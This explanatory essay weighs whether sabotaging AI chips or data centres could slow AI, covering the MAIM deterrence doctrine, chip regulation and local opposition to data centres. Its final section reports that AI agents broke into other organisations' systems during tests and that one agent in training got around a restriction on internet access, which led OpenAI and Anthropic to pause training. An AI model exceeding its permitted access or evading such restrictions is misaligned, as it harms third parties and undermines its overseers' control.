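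The argument that sabotage would increase secrecy is stronger. After the Berlin blackout of January 2026, the city's energy senator wanted to restrict public information about infrastructure, and an attack on chips could easily prompt similar demands. Campaigners would then find it harder to check whether a government was enforcing its own rules. Secrecy towards the public need not prevent inspection, though, since the 1991 agreement on exchanging weapon locations was classified.

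Chips are already a security matter. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, according to The Business Times. Sabotage could militarise chips further by giving the police and the armed forces more control over the places where companies make and use them. Governments could still negotiate inspections of militarised chips, as they have for nuclear missiles, but protest groups would have less influence over those negotiations than over an ordinary bill.

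### Could a shock prompt regulation?

Shocks do sometimes produce laws, and American chip policy in 2026 is a good example. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort to remove another chip bill from the defence package. In November 2026, news reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. China called the espionage allegations unfounded, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the three bills were gaining momentum within days, although the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections had also helped.

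Lawmakers had already introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, so the scandal helped advance an existing bill. A saboteur might hope to do the same for a bill to slow AI, but legislators tend to act against whoever they blame. The scandal cast doubt on a chip company, and Congress turned to controls on chip companies. When activists damaged animal laboratories and arms factories, Britain and the United States passed laws against the activists or banned their groups. A chip shortage would also be a good argument for subsidising more fabs.

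Sabotage could more plausibly help lawful limits indirectly. After an attack, a government might, for security reasons, make data centre operators register their chips and report losses, and a later government could use the register to enforce a limit. Germany's new infrastructure law already requires similar reports. However, officials would design such a register to help keep the chips running, and might never share it with a regulator who wanted some of them turned off.

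### When states threaten sabotage

Some strategists think governments could restrain one another by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

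A country that races to build superintelligence gives its rivals reason to disable the project, because it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate them. If the country expects its rivals to act, it has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it may be, and includes the threat of sabotage among several ways the world might handle advanced AI.

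The proposal depends on three conditions. Each government must make clear what it would not tolerate and how it might respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. Governments must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, preferably through inspections. And only states that respond rationally to threats may have large numbers of AI chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the threat of sabotage to a voluntary moratorium, which they think would collapse because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. Yet their own plan also needs verification, since they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences, records and inspections. The threat of sabotage would therefore supplement compute governance.

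The first difficulty is that the prize could be enormous. If a country gains *G* by winning the race and loses *C* if its rivals disable the project, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above

*G* / (*G* + *C*).

If a rival stands to gain as much as it could lose, a 50% chance of its project being detected in time is enough to deter it, but if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Few governments could be that sure of detecting a rival's project in time, especially if the decisive advance came from a better algorithm on existing chips.

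Another objection is the risk of escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a country has to carry out its threat only if it is attacked, but under MAIM, a government might have to attack a country that has not attacked anyone, based on intelligence that could be wrong. The target may also have nuclear weapons. A disabled project can start again, so rivals would have to keep watching and be prepared to repeat the threat.

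Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. Outside analysts think Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Iran still had roughly 19,000 by 2015, when it agreed to cut the number to about 6,000 and accept closer inspection. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, as sanctions probably did, but the large reduction came from the agreement. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium. This is only one country during a conflict, but it shows that an attack can end the inspectors' access that a lawful limit needs.

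None of this reasoning applies to a protest group. Such a group could destroy at most a tiny share of the world's chips, so it could not threaten to disable an entire project as a state can. Unlike a government, it cannot guarantee that complying would protect a company from attack, because it cannot speak for other groups or even for its own former members. It also could not demand an inspection to check whether a company had complied. MAIM's designers want to keep the means of disruption away from unpredictable groups because they regard such groups as one of the dangers.

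### Data centres that residents have stopped

The largest disruption of AI construction by ordinary citizens has been lawful. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst's count of 48 American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted more than 48 in the first three months of 2026 alone, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports the same organisation's count for the next quarter as 45 blocked projects worth $68 billion. Estimates of outright cancellations in the third quarter differ. Heatmap's estimate, cited in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), is higher than the one by the research company Relae, cited in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

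| Period | What the researchers counted | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled (Relae) | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
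| July–September 2026 | Cancelled (Heatmap) | — | About $130 billion | Random Lengths News |

The rows can't be added into a total, because a delayed project may still go ahead or be counted again later as cancelled. Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and planned investment is disclosed for only about 60% of projects.

Relae's figures at least show who stopped each project. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The average project was worth $4 billion. By comparison, the November occupation in Amsterdam only briefly interrupted work on one project.

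Residents and councils deserve most of the credit, and few of them were trying to slow AI. According to Data Center Watch, the groups now joining the opposition are concerned with energy, water, land use and electricity bills. Opposition sometimes fails, as in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion project began weeks after residents voted against it.

It's harder to say how much these cancellations have delayed AI. Large data centre operators still expected to spend about $745 billion in 2026, and many projects run late for other reasons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a forecast that up to half of the projects due that year could slip, and listed shortages of power and grid equipment alongside local opposition. According to Latitude Media (2026), 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Some of the developments that residents stopped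 might have been late anyway.

Restrictions on whole areas could matter more, because they leave developers fewer places to go. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that acted before anyone had applied to build. Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused data centre construction for 18 months, and Independence County in Arkansas paused it until 2031. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres had advanced in the 2026 elections, although the briefing found little evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins.

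Sabotage could weaken local opposition to data centres. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. Many of those people would not want to be associated with arson, and a councillor who refused permission for a data centre soon after an attack might seem to be giving in to it. No study has tested whether an attack changes how councillors vote.

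### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, after the discovery that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused most other training and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

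Anthropic announced a narrower pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

The companies reportedly paused because of how their own systems behaved. Protesters had asked for a pause, including at the March rally outside Anthropic's office, but there is no evidence that they caused these pauses. Each company also acted alone and could restart when it chose, whereas the protesters want a pause that binds every developer.
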